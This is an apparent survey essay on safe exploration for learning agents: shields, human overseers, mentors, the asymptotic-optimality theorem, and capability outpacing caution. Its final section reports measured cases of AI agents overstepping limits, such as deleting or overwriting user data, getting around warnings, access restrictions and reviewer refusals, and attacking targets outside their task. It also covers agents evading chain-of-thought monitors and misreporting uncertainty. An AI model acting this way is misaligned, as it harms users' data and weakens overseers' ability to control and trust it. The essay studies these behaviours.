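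Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a safe enough policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They therefore used a stricter test that a computer can run quickly. The stricter test makes the robot more cautious than it needs to be. In the height example, it raises the estimated risk of getting stuck from 20% to 40%.

They also simulated a rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars, using height measurements taken from orbit. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but only climb slopes of up to 5 degrees. They measured success by how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain.

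| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| no requirement | 3,214 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 98% | 7,680 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. This fits Turner's claim that a competent agent has its own reason to explore safely, at least when the danger is to the agent itself. But of the three cautious rovers, the one that accepted the most risk learned the most, so an agent whose only goal was to learn might choose a lower safety level than its owner would.

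Safe exploration requires avoiding unsafe steps as well as being able to return. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested the two requirements separately on a smaller area of Mars. A rover that avoided unsafe steps but didn't plan its return soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. A rover that planned only for its return also failed, because every place was reachable in its model. A rover that met both requirements explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach.

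Ray and colleagues object that this rule, like the ban that would prevent omelettes, excludes good irreversible steps. It can also fail to prevent harm to others. For example, a rover that runs over a cat may still be able to drive home.

### Shields

If engineers can state a safety rule precisely, they can enforce it with a shield, which blocks any action that could break the rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this idea into reinforcement learning. To build a shield, engineers need a model of how the relevant part of the world works, but they don't need to know the best way to do the task.

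Blocking the last step before an accident can be too late. Suppose a robot stands on flat ground beside an icy slope with water at the bottom. The slope has an upper and a lower square. Whatever the robot does on the upper square, it slides to the lower one, and from there into the water. A shield for this world can be worked out backwards:

1. Mark the water as unsafe.
2. Mark any square where every action could lead to an unsafe square. This adds the lower square.
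3. Repeat until there is nothing new to mark. This adds the upper square.
4. Block every action that could take the robot from an unmarked square to a marked one.

The shield stops the robot from stepping onto the ice. This works even if the robot has never fallen into the water and doesn't have staying dry as a goal. But the shield would let the robot walk onto the ice if the engineers had left it out of the model.

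The calculation also takes more computing power as the model grows. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) speeds it up by splitting the model into connected parts. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) studies shields with a weaker guarantee, which limit the probability of harm. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies shields that need less prior knowledge because the model is learned. But learning a model takes data, and if the agent has to collect that data in the real world, it again risks causing harm while it learns.

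### A person ready to intervene

People can recognise some dangers that nobody can define with a precise rule. Saunders and colleagues had a human overseer watch every frame as an agent learned to play an Atari game. Whenever the agent chose an action that the overseer considered catastrophic, the overseer replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a neural network trained on the overseer's decisions took over the blocking.

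Losing at Atari isn't a catastrophe, so the researchers chose certain events to count as catastrophes. These were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. An overseer could prevent each of these at the last moment, which made the job much easier than on the icy slope.

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong blocker also worked on an agent that the researchers had previously trained to seek out the forbidden area. A blocker can therefore contain an agent with a bad objective, provided it detects every dangerous action.

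The researchers also tried penalties without blocking. In Pong, the penalty exceeded anything the agent could gain in an episode, so entering the forbidden area was never worth it. The agent still entered it occasionally. It had learned to stay away, but it forgot this as training continued and had to repeat the mistake to relearn it. This was a failure of competence, since the penalty was large enough and the agent had already experienced it.

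Road Runner went wrong for a different reason. Losing a life at the right moment let the agent replay part of the first level, where it could score more points than on the second. The blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another, which was to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. The blocker probably missed this because its training data contained nothing like it. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in that data, which cut the death rate to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. But deaths never stopped completely, because the reward favoured dying and the agent's exploration therefore worked as a search for gaps in the blocker.

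Saunders and colleagues estimated the human labour as

time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area, it tried to enter only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples from that agent would take about 110 days. So a blocker can be harder to build for a more competent agent, because the agent makes fewer of the mistakes the blocker has to learn from. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, the estimate was at least a year of watching.

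According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), existing systems for robots that learn in the real world generally rely on a human operator to watch the robot, decide when to take over and supply the correction. The paper's system gives these jobs to a second agent that learns alongside the robot, and keeps a person as backup. This should save labour, but the second agent has to become good at preventing accidents while it is still learning.

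### Who defines the harm

Each of these methods needs a definition of harm and the skill to avoid it, and the two can come from different places.

| Method | Who defines the harm | Where the skill comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained decision process | designer, by writing costs and limits | the agent's own experience |
| Keeping a way home | user, by choosing the home state and safety level | planning with prior knowledge of the terrain |
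| Shield | engineer, by writing a rule | the engineer's model of the world |
| Human intervention | overseer, by judging each action | the overseer, then a network that imitates them |

In every case, people define what counts as unsafe, and they can leave something out. For example, Safety Gym's easier goal-reaching environments contain a vase, but hitting it doesn't count toward the robot's constraint. A robot could therefore satisfy its constraint perfectly throughout training and still break the vase whenever that helped it reach its goal.

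After Safety Gym came out, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that constraints in general are part of the objective the designer gives the agent, specified slightly differently from the reward. On this view, constrained optimisation is mostly a way of writing the right objective, which is an alignment task, though he allowed that it also restrains exploration during training. The mathematics supports treating constraints as part of the objective, since an agent with a Lagrange multiplier maximises a reward with an extra term.

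Ray and colleagues had already answered a similar criticism that constraints only move the alignment problem elsewhere. They agreed that designers can get costs wrong, but said methods for learning rewards from people can learn costs too. They also expected costs to transfer better between tasks. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for another, but "do not physically strike a human" applies to both. This is plausible, but the Safety Gym tests didn't examine it, because the researchers wrote all the costs themselves.

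Rohin Shah, in the same discussion as Hubinger, emphasised that the methods do more than define harm. He said that engineers who want no collisions at all while training a self-driving car can use their own knowledge to guide the training, for example through shielding or human intervention. He also saw the Safety Gym algorithms as attempts to make agents explore better, for instance by keeping them from forgetting that they crashed into a wall and doing it again.

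Hubinger's and Shah's points are compatible. The Pong agent kept making the mistake even though the penalty was large enough, so a correct definition of harm is not sufficient. Skill is not sufficient either, because a perfectly skilled robot in Safety Gym could still hit the vase if hitting it carries no penalty.

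## The view that exploration stays a problem for a competent agent

Shlegeris kept safe exploration on his list of problems that disappear with competence, because an agent that knows an experiment is dangerous has its own reason to avoid it. This protects people only if the agent wants to avoid the same dangers they do. The agent must also be able to learn about a danger without running into it, and must do so before it becomes able to do the dangerous thing. Critics have questioned each of these assumptions.

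### Exploring for the wrong goal

Hubinger and Shah's discussion of constraints was part of a longer exchange in 2019 and 2020 about what safe exploration is. Shah pointed out that "exploration" covers two activities. Within an episode, an agent may gather information to use before the episode ends. For example, OpenAI Five, a system that played the computer game Dota 2, would check the health of a monster called Roshan. The system's designers had varied Roshan's health between training games. Across episodes, an agent gives up reward now so that training can improve its later performance.

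Ordinary training encourages an agent to check on Roshan, since this helps it win its current game. It doesn't encourage an agent to lose one game to do better in the next, so designers have to build that in, for example with random actions or a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Hubinger thought that research on safe exploration was really about making this built-in exploration less harmful. One of Safety Gym's developers predicted that episodes would eventually disappear, since people learn well without them. Hubinger agreed that exploration within and across episodes would then merge. Another participant expected it would still matter whether training rewards a given piece of exploration.

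He objected to defining safe exploration as the avoidance of accidental mistakes, because it is unclear whose accidents count. To an engineer, any failure she didn't intend is an accident, and that includes most of AI safety. If an accident is anything that earns a low reward, the term covers every failure to cope with a new situation. And if it is something the agent itself didn't intend and wouldn't endorse, then avoiding it is "just a capabilities problem". On that last reading, Hubinger and Turner agree. (Shah replied that he had only been reporting how machine learning researchers use the term. He also doubted that it made sense for very powerful systems.)

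Hubinger was more worried about an agent that has learned the wrong goal. His example is an agent that was supposed to learn to reach the end of a maze but learned to look for a green arrow instead. In a larger maze, it will explore to find the arrow, and exploring will make it better at finding arrows. But it has no reason to try both the arrow and the end of the maze to see which one people wanted. An agent with a fixed goal should welcome changes that help it pursue that goal, but not changes to the goal itself.

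Langosco and colleagues observed much the same failure in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to jump over obstacles to get a coin. According to Benjamin Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and by the end of training the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and ran to the right-hand wall. Its skill at crossing gaps and avoiding enemies had carried over to the new levels, but its apparent goal of getting the coin had not.

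Crude exploration is easier to reason about than clever exploration in one respect, because random actions don't depend on the agent's goals. Hubinger argued that with random exploration, if the agent is otherwise safe, engineers only have to make sure that its surroundings are safe on average. When an agent learns how to explore, the same policy chooses its experiments and its work, so a bad goal affects both. Shah objected that random exploration isn't safe in the usual sense, since it can still lead the agent into a trap.

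Shah's answer to the maze problem was that an agent can explore goals the same way it explores anything else, by weighing the value of information, as long as it is uncertain about what people want. Like the robot that asked its owner about the vase, the maze agent would ask whenever the answer was worth the effort of asking. But if training has left it completely sure that the arrow is the goal, it won't ask even when asking takes almost no effort.

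Hubinger accepted this but thought it left most of the problem unsolved. He didn't know what the right uncertainty over goals would be, how to train an agent to have it, or how to check that the agent had it. Shah had already said that his answer assumed a well-specified set of possible goals. The agent in CoinRun showed no sign of uncertainty about whether the coin was its goal.

### When is an experiment worth the risk?

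An agent's goal doesn't have to be as wrong as that. Suppose a robot knows a route to the door that returns 6 points. A second route, which it has never tried, returns 8 points but has a probability q of wrecking the robot, in which case it returns 0. The second route returns 8(1 − q) points on average, which is more than 6 if q is below 25%.

Now suppose that people also lose 90 points if the robot is wrecked, perhaps because it would fall down a stairwell and hit someone. To them, the new route is worth 8(1 − q) − 90q, which is more than 6 only if q is below 2/98, or about 2%.

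If q is between 2% and 25%, the robot will take the new route even if it knows the risk exactly, though people would rather it didn't. At 10%, for example, the new route is worth 7.2 points by the robot's reward and −1.8 by the standard of the people around it. A less competent robot that overestimated the risk at 30% would be safer, because it would stay on the old route.

The gap between the thresholds depends on how often the robot can use what it learns. Suppose the new route is either always fine or certain to wreck the robot on the first try, and the robot will make n trips. The robot's threshold stays at 25%, because its possible gains and losses both grow in proportion to n. If a wreck also harms people by H points, their threshold is 2n/(8n + H).

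| Trips | Robot's threshold | People's threshold, H = 90 | People's threshold, H = 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 25% | 11.8% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 25% | 22.5% | 2.0% |

People should therefore accept more risk from a robot that will use the route for years than from one that will use it once. The robot's own caution is nearly enough when the harms are modest and the trips are many, but it isn't enough for the severe harms that safe exploration is mainly about.

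Someone who agrees with Turner can reply that this only shows that the robot has the wrong reward. If its designer includes the 90 points, the robot's threshold will match everyone else's, and it will explore as people would want. This reply works, but it makes part of safe exploration an alignment problem. Even with the corrected reward, the robot needs a good estimate of q before it sets off.

### What the agent believes before it starts

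In principle, an agent's beliefs determine a best way to explore, called Bayes-optimal exploration. The agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each way the world might work, and updates it with Bayes' rule. It chooses the policy with the highest expected return across these possible worlds, accounting for what it would learn along the way and how it would use that knowledge. It needs no separate rule for exploring and tries something unfamiliar when the value of the information exceeds the expected loss from trying it.

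*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. The first always yields a reward of ½. The second yields either 0 forever, or 0 until some unknown step and 1 at every step from then on. The agent's prior assigns probability ½ to the second action always yielding 0 and ¼ to it yielding 1 from the start, and spreads the remaining ¼ over later starting steps. The discount factor is 0.9.

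On a scale where collecting ½ forever is worth 0.5, trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.59

so the agent should explore early on. But suppose it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing. It should now be 102/103 sure that the action never pays, and another try is worth at most

(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + 1/103 ≈ 0.46

From then on, the agent keeps choosing the action with reward ½, even if the other action would have started giving a higher reward at step 101. A Bayes-optimal agent can therefore never get that higher reward and still have made no mistake, given its beliefs.

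A prior matters even more when the first mistake is irreversible. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two possible worlds. In one, action *a* gives a reward of 1 at every step, and taking action *b* once leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the actions are swapped. An agent with no other information has to choose based on its prior, and by the time it has any evidence, it is either safe or in the trap. Choosing by coin toss would give it a 50% chance of ending up in the trap in either world.

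More intelligence doesn't help here, because the agent has nothing to reason from. A defender of Turner can fairly say that real agents are rarely in this position. A robot helicopter can start with a model of gravity before its first flight, and Amodei and colleagues suggested that an agent could learn about tigers from a book. Kosoy similarly argues that for any task a person can do, the relevant knowledge already exists. It is difficult to give the agent that knowledge, though, because much of it is complicated, intuitive or hard to write down.

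### Curiosity and the cat

A Bayes-optimal agent with an unlucky prior may never learn to do well, so one might ask for a stronger guarantee. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in any world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate,

V*(hₜ) − V(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

with probability 1. Here hₜ is everything that has happened up to step t, V is the value of the agent's own policy from there on, and V* is the value of the best possible policy. This looks like a modest requirement. The agent can take as long as it likes, and because the comparison starts from wherever the agent now is, mistakes in the past don't count. An agent in an inescapable trap even satisfies the condition, since no policy would do any better there.

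Cohen and his co-authors proved that this modest requirement is dangerous. Their theorem assumes that the true world contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to nearly the highest possible reward forever. Under that assumption, for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or it becomes inaccessible to the agent. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never again meets a recognisable situation in which it could bring the event about with at least some fixed probability.

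In the paper's title, the event is the agent's destruction. Either something destroys the agent, or the agent permanently loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can no longer find a way to destroy itself must have lost much of its power to act. The theorem applies equally to events that matter more to people, such as the destruction of a city.

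The proof depends on showing that the agent has to try everything:

1. Suppose the agent keeps meeting a certain kind of situation but tries a certain plan there only a limited number of times, say five.
2. Imagine another world that is identical except that the sixth attempt leads to the highest possible reward forever.
3. Everything the agent has seen fits both worlds equally well, so it behaves the same way in both.
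4. In the imagined world, the agent keeps passing up the best option, so it is not asymptotically optimal.
5. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try the plan again and again without end, and the same goes for every other plan a computer could follow.

If one of those plans has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving a hundred attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand. (One of the three authors wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.)

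Cohen and colleagues chose this very general setting so that nobody could expect the difficulty to go away as AI advances, the way self-driving car crashes might. They also looked at three existing agents that are asymptotically optimal in the strong sense or a weaker one. One repeatedly picks a possible world at random, in proportion to how likely it seems, and acts for a while as if that world were real. The other two explore when they expect to gain enough information. All three end up destroyed or incapacitated, even if the true world contains a heaven.

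But the theorem only rules out having both a guarantee of eventually acting optimally in every possible world and a guarantee of safety in a dangerous one. It doesn't show that a competent agent will destroy itself, because an agent that cares about its future reward can give up the first guarantee, as Bayes-optimal agents do. Cohen and colleagues call this reasonable. The theorem does count against imagining the limit of competence as an agent that starts out ignorant and can be relied on to master any world, because such an agent will sooner or later destroy itself if it can.

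### Asking for help

Several researchers have found that they can restore useful guarantees by letting the agent ask someone who already knows what is safe. In Kosoy's version, the agent may delegate any action to an advisor. The advisor acts, and the agent sees what the advisor did and what happened next. The advisor has to satisfy two conditions:

- it never takes an action that leads into a trap
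- it has at least some small probability of taking the best long-term action

The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about the world and how the advisor behaves, and drops any that become too improbable. From time to time it picks one of the remaining hypotheses at random and follows the best policy under it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is probably safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. In the world with two actions and a trap, a single delegation is enough, because the advisor never takes the fatal action.

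Kosoy proved that the agent's average regret over time shrinks in proportion to the fourth root of 1 − γ as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The number of delegations grows only as the inverse of that root. If γ rises from 0.9999 to 0.99999999, the agent looks about 10,000 times further ahead but needs only about ten times as many delegations. The agent can also perform much better than its advisor, who may choose almost at random as long as every choice is safe. However, the proof requires a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses, and the guarantee gets weaker as the number of hypotheses grows.

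Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all its exploring to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more by doing so. In any computable world, it performs at least as well as the mentor in the long run, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. The mentor must be someone who wouldn't take dangerous actions, but doesn't have to be able to recognise them.

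In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) found that limited help from a mentor isn't always enough to prevent catastrophe. In their model, each step's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. They proved that an agent that asks for help less and less often is, in the worst case, nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would never cause one.

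This worst case combines many tiny risks. Suppose the agent faces a million situations, spread evenly over 10,000 types. Each type has a safe action and a slightly risky one, and knowing which is which for one type doesn't help identify the safe action for the others. The risky action causes a catastrophe one time in 40,000 on average. If the agent can ask only 1,000 questions, it has to guess for at least 9,000 types and will be wrong about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000.

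To avoid this, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy comes from a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. They also assume that an action the mentor considers right in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here m(x) is what the mentor would do in situation x, μ is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, and L sets how quickly advice becomes unreliable as situations differ. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, but before acting, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor has shown it the same action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor. Plaut and colleagues proved that the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks both fall to zero as the number of steps grows.

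That agent only had to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward, in worlds with irreversible errors, no resets and infinitely many states. Allowing infinitely many states matters because an agent in the real world never meets exactly the same situation twice, whereas Kosoy's agent could eventually ask about every state. In return, the result guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor, not that it will do better.

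The number of questions is the main practical problem. For T steps in a world that takes n numbers to describe, the bound grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, a million steps would need

- about 32,000 questions if n is 1
- about 530,000 if n is 10
- about 930,000 if n is 100

So with 100 numbers, the agent could be asking on more than nine steps out of ten. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest that giving the agent some initial data would help a lot.

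*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent with several mentors. The agent hands control to one of them whenever its expected value falls to a set low level, and occasionally at random for long stretches. Over a million steps, it performs about as well as the best mentor from all but roughly 10,000 of those steps, again ignoring constants.

Plaut's research agenda also describes a result he proved with Sarah Liaw for an agent that has nobody to ask. The agent can always decline to act, for a reward of 0. It knows that acting is worthwhile in completely familiar situations, and that rewards don't drop suddenly as situations become less familiar. If acting in a familiar situation earns 1 point, and each unit of unfamiliarity can lower this by at most half a point, the worst possible reward three units away is −0.5. The agent can therefore explore outwards while keeping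 the loss from each mistake small. This works because the assumptions rule out worlds where a single step can lead to disaster.

### Is needing help a lack of capability?

The definition of capability used so far includes how much an agent knows, so an agent that has to ask a mentor lacks some capability at that moment. Deciding when to ask is also a skill. All the proofs about mentors depend on something like the self-knowledge that Shlegeris expected very capable systems to have. For example, Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are.

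Knowing when to ask for help can be hard in practice. Plaut and others tested several methods for deciding when an agent in CoinRun should ask. Two sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking on randomly chosen levels. One of the two best methods gave the agent a fixed chance of asking at every step, so the longer a level took, the more likely the agent was to have asked. Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun. If the wrong place were deadly, the agent might reach it before asking.

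However, the missing knowledge in these theorems is different from a lack of skill. In Kosoy's two worlds, even a better planner or a faster learner would need someone to tell it which action is fatal. One can still call this a capability problem, but improving the agent alone can't solve it.

A mentor also teaches the agent people's preferences as well as facts. The agent in Plaut and colleagues' model never sees a reward and learns only from what the mentor does. If the mentor drives around the vase, the robot learns to do the same, even if nobody has written down a penalty for breaking vases. The mentor's actions reflect both what is dangerous to the robot and what people would mind, and an agent that copies them doesn't need to tell the two apart. This approach is only as good as the mentor, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that where no reliably safe mentor exists, it may be better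 not to use AI at all.

The agent also has to be willing to ask. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty to avoid asking. He wants to use the method while training the agent, so that it stays unsure about its true objective and has a reason to ask. This resembles Shah's answer about the maze, and Hubinger's question of how to produce such an agent applies here too.

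### Able before careful

The theorems about mentors compare an agent with someone who already knows what is safe. For some of the things a very capable agent could do, there may be no such person. A commenter on Shlegeris's post argued that reasoning about the limit of competence hides this problem. In that limit, the agent will be better than people at everything, including safety, but that isn't much of a guarantee if people would be hopeless at operating some new technology safely. The commenter noted that humans are far better than chimpanzees at AI safety and still may not be good enough at it.

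On this view, the order in which an agent gains skills matters, because it might become able to do something before it can do it safely. The comment compares two systems, Alice and Bob, where Alice has more wisdom relative to her power. If both improve without limit, both become arbitrarily powerful and wise, but it would make sense to trust Alice much more at every point along the way.

Here is how this could happen, with invented numbers. Suppose each system can do ten new things in its first year and, as its power grows, twice as many each year after that. At first, each new thing has a 0.1% chance of being a disaster that the system fails to foresee. If Alice's chance of such an error falls each year to a quarter of what it was, her risk is 1% in the first year, then 0.5%, then 0.25%, and it never adds up to more than 2%. If Bob's chance of an error halves each year, his risk stays at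 1% a year, so his chance of avoiding disaster for a century is only 37%. Both will eventually make almost no errors per action, so the difference between them doesn't appear in a thought experiment about the limit alone.

Something similar happens on a small scale in robotics. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) measures how robots learn when nobody resets them after a failure. It reports that a method that plans ahead to avoid traps still often gets stuck early in learning. The paper's remedy is a separate safety layer, which estimates the robot's chance of getting back to where it started and takes over when that chance is too low.

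There is also some evidence that knowing one's limits can lag behind other skills. Plaut and his colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to 15 language models and examined the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. Among models trained for conversation, the more capable ones were no better calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 90% weren't any closer to being right 90% of the time. But answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be right, and this pattern was stronger in more capable models. So the more capable models had better information about when they were likely to be wrong, even though their probabilities remained inaccurate. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from judging whether an experiment is dangerous.

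One reply is that a wise enough agent would notice that its power had outgrown its judgement and slow down. Bob could stop gaining power until his judgement caught up, or redesign himself to be more like Alice. The commenter thought this might well happen, and that even slightly superhuman wisdom might make a system extremely cautious. But Bob would need enough wisdom to look for that option, and he would have to find it before the disaster. The commenter also conceded that this may not be an alignment problem. Being careful is a skill, so a careless agent lacks a capability. If so, more capability would solve the problem, but only if it is the right kind and comes early enough.

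### Exploration as low regret

A commenter on one of Hubinger's posts proposed that safe exploration need not be a separate problem. The proposal treats all of an agent's episodes as a single long decision problem and measures the agent's total regret. If catastrophes are possible, they will make up most of that total, so any agent with low regret must be avoiding them while still gathering useful information. Safe exploration and learning in general would then share the aim of designing learners with low regret.

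This works for the robot with the untried route, provided that its reward includes the harm to people. Over 100 trips, a robot that never tries a good route misses out on 200 points, while one that tries a bad route loses the 600 points it could have earned on the old route, plus 90 for the harm. A learner that minimises expected regret therefore tries the route if q is below 200/890, or about 22.5%, the same threshold as in the table. With a harm of 9,000 points, the potential loss rises to 9,600, so the learner tries the route only if q is much lower.

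The definition of regret matters, though. Many researchers compare an agent only with what it could still have achieved from its current position. By that measure, an agent that enters Kosoy's trap on its first step has no regret from its second step onwards, because every action in the trap gives a reward of 0. Others require only that the average regret per step falls to zero, which allows any number of catastrophes as long as they become rare enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore asked for the stricter condition that the total extra chance of catastrophe fall to zero.

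The 2025 sequel gives the proposal some support. It proves that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in this stricter sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, so safety and good learning go together in that setting. But the guarantee depends on the mentor. Kosoy's example shows that in a world with traps and no mentor or other outside source of knowledge, no learner can guarantee low regret, however competent it is.

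## What happens as real agents become more capable

The theorems about traps and mentors describe idealised learners. Most AI agents in use today are language models with tools that let them run commands, edit files or use a graphical desktop. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have measured how often such agents do harm that nobody asked for, and have sometimes run the same test on successive models.

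Older experiments suggested that more capable agents might do more harm. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained reinforcement learning agents of varying ability on deliberately flawed rewards. The more capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the intended one. For example, when a traffic simulation rewarded average speed instead of short journeys, the stronger agents held cars back at the on-ramp to keep traffic on the motorway moving fast. These agents had only a coded reward to guide them, whereas a language-model agent gets a request in ordinary words and has training data that contains a great deal about what people object to.

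### Meaning to and managing to

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) used 90 tasks on a simulated desktop computer to test nine models for blind goal-directedness, their term for pursuing a user's goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context.

In a third of the tasks, the danger comes from something the agent finds while doing the task. For example, a user asks it to share agenda notes with colleagues, and the file also contains private notes. In another third, the instructions are incomplete. For example, a user asks the agent to run the script that tidies a folder, but there are two scripts, and an agent that picks one by its name may delete every file. The remaining tasks are contradictory or impossible, such as protecting confidential files by giving everyone full access to them.

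Another language model then read each agent's reasoning and actions, and judged whether the agent intended the undesired action and whether it carried it out. Its verdicts matched human verdicts about 94% of the time on a sample of 48 runs. The last column below divides the second figure by the first.

| Model | Intended it | Carried it out | Share of intentions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% | 20% |
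| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 21.1% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 54.1% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 35.5% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% | 61% |

The two smallest models, at the top of the table, did the least damage, but only because they usually failed to finish their tasks. Their intentions were about as bad as GPT-5's. Capability therefore seems to make agents more harmful if we count only the damage, but there is no clear trend in their intentions. The Claude models had better intentions, which Shayegani and colleagues link to training for computer use, so their lower scores may not come from general ability.

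These models are now old. The average intention rate of 80.8% also can't be used to estimate the rate in everyday use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably produced the behaviour.

Ignorance only partly explains the behavior that the paper calls "blind". Some agents thought hard about how to do a task without considering whether to do it. Others justified an undesired action by saying that the user had asked for it, which requires noticing that it needed justifying. When the experimenters told agents to consider safety and context, or to pause and reflect before acting, the agents did better but still often went wrong. Those prompts contained no new facts about the files on the desktop, so any improvement came from knowledge that the agents already had, or could have got by looking, but weren't using.

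### The same tests for successive models

OpenAI publishes a system card with each major model that reports its safety test results. One test gives an agent a task in which it could overwrite a user's own changes and data, and checks whether it can finish without doing so. In the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, scored slightly below its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at avoiding overwrites. The two models tied on a combined measure that also required finishing the task.

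Comparing GPT-5.6 with earlier models is difficult because OpenAI tested and released the earlier ones with extra instructions to be cautious, but trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them. Within the new family, though, skill seemed to help, since the larger models were generally better than the smaller ones at completing complex tasks without disturbing the user's edits.

OpenAI also replayed coding sessions from its own staff, with the new model taking over partway through and a simulator replacing the tools. A monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. That criterion is close to a definition of a negative side effect. Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. OpenAI suspects that this was partly because Sol was more persistent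 at the highest reasoning effort. Instructions that emphasised persistence could make the problem worse.

The next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, did much better. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Destructive action in that work | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Any harmful outcome, with written rules on when to ask | 8.0% | 3.0% |
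| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get around a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |

In the replayed coding sessions, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour.

Astra is far more capable than Sol, so these results fit the view that side effects disappear with competence. But any of several changes in training could also have produced the improvement without a gain in general ability. OpenAI changed how it trained the model, from the data used at the start to the grading during reinforcement learning. It taught Astra to be careful with consequential actions and penalised unauthorised ones.

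Comparing the three GPT-5.6 models helps separate the two explanations, because they belong to one generation and OpenAI presumably trained them similarly. In the office tests, the rate of harmful outcomes was 19.7% for Luna, the cheapest model, 13.5% for Terra, the middle model, and 18.8% for Sol. When all three had written rules on when to ask the user, Sol had the highest rate. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these results show no sign that greater general ability reduced harmful outcomes.

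Flags may also have fallen partly because the monitor missed more misbehaviour. The monitor judges misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. In the same system card, OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Tests that count what the agent did are less affected, though a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would at work. OpenAI warns that a score of zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

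Total harm can also rise when the rate falls. If Astra produces 47 flags for every 100 that Sol produced on the same work, the total number of flags returns to its old level once people give Astra about 2.1 times as much work. People also tend to trust better agents with more access, so each accident can do more harm.

### Attacks nobody requested

In a hacking test, an agent may attack something outside its task. If a more capable model completes more of these attacks than its predecessor, it may be more inclined to attempt them or just better at carrying them out.

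A rate of completed attacks combines two things:

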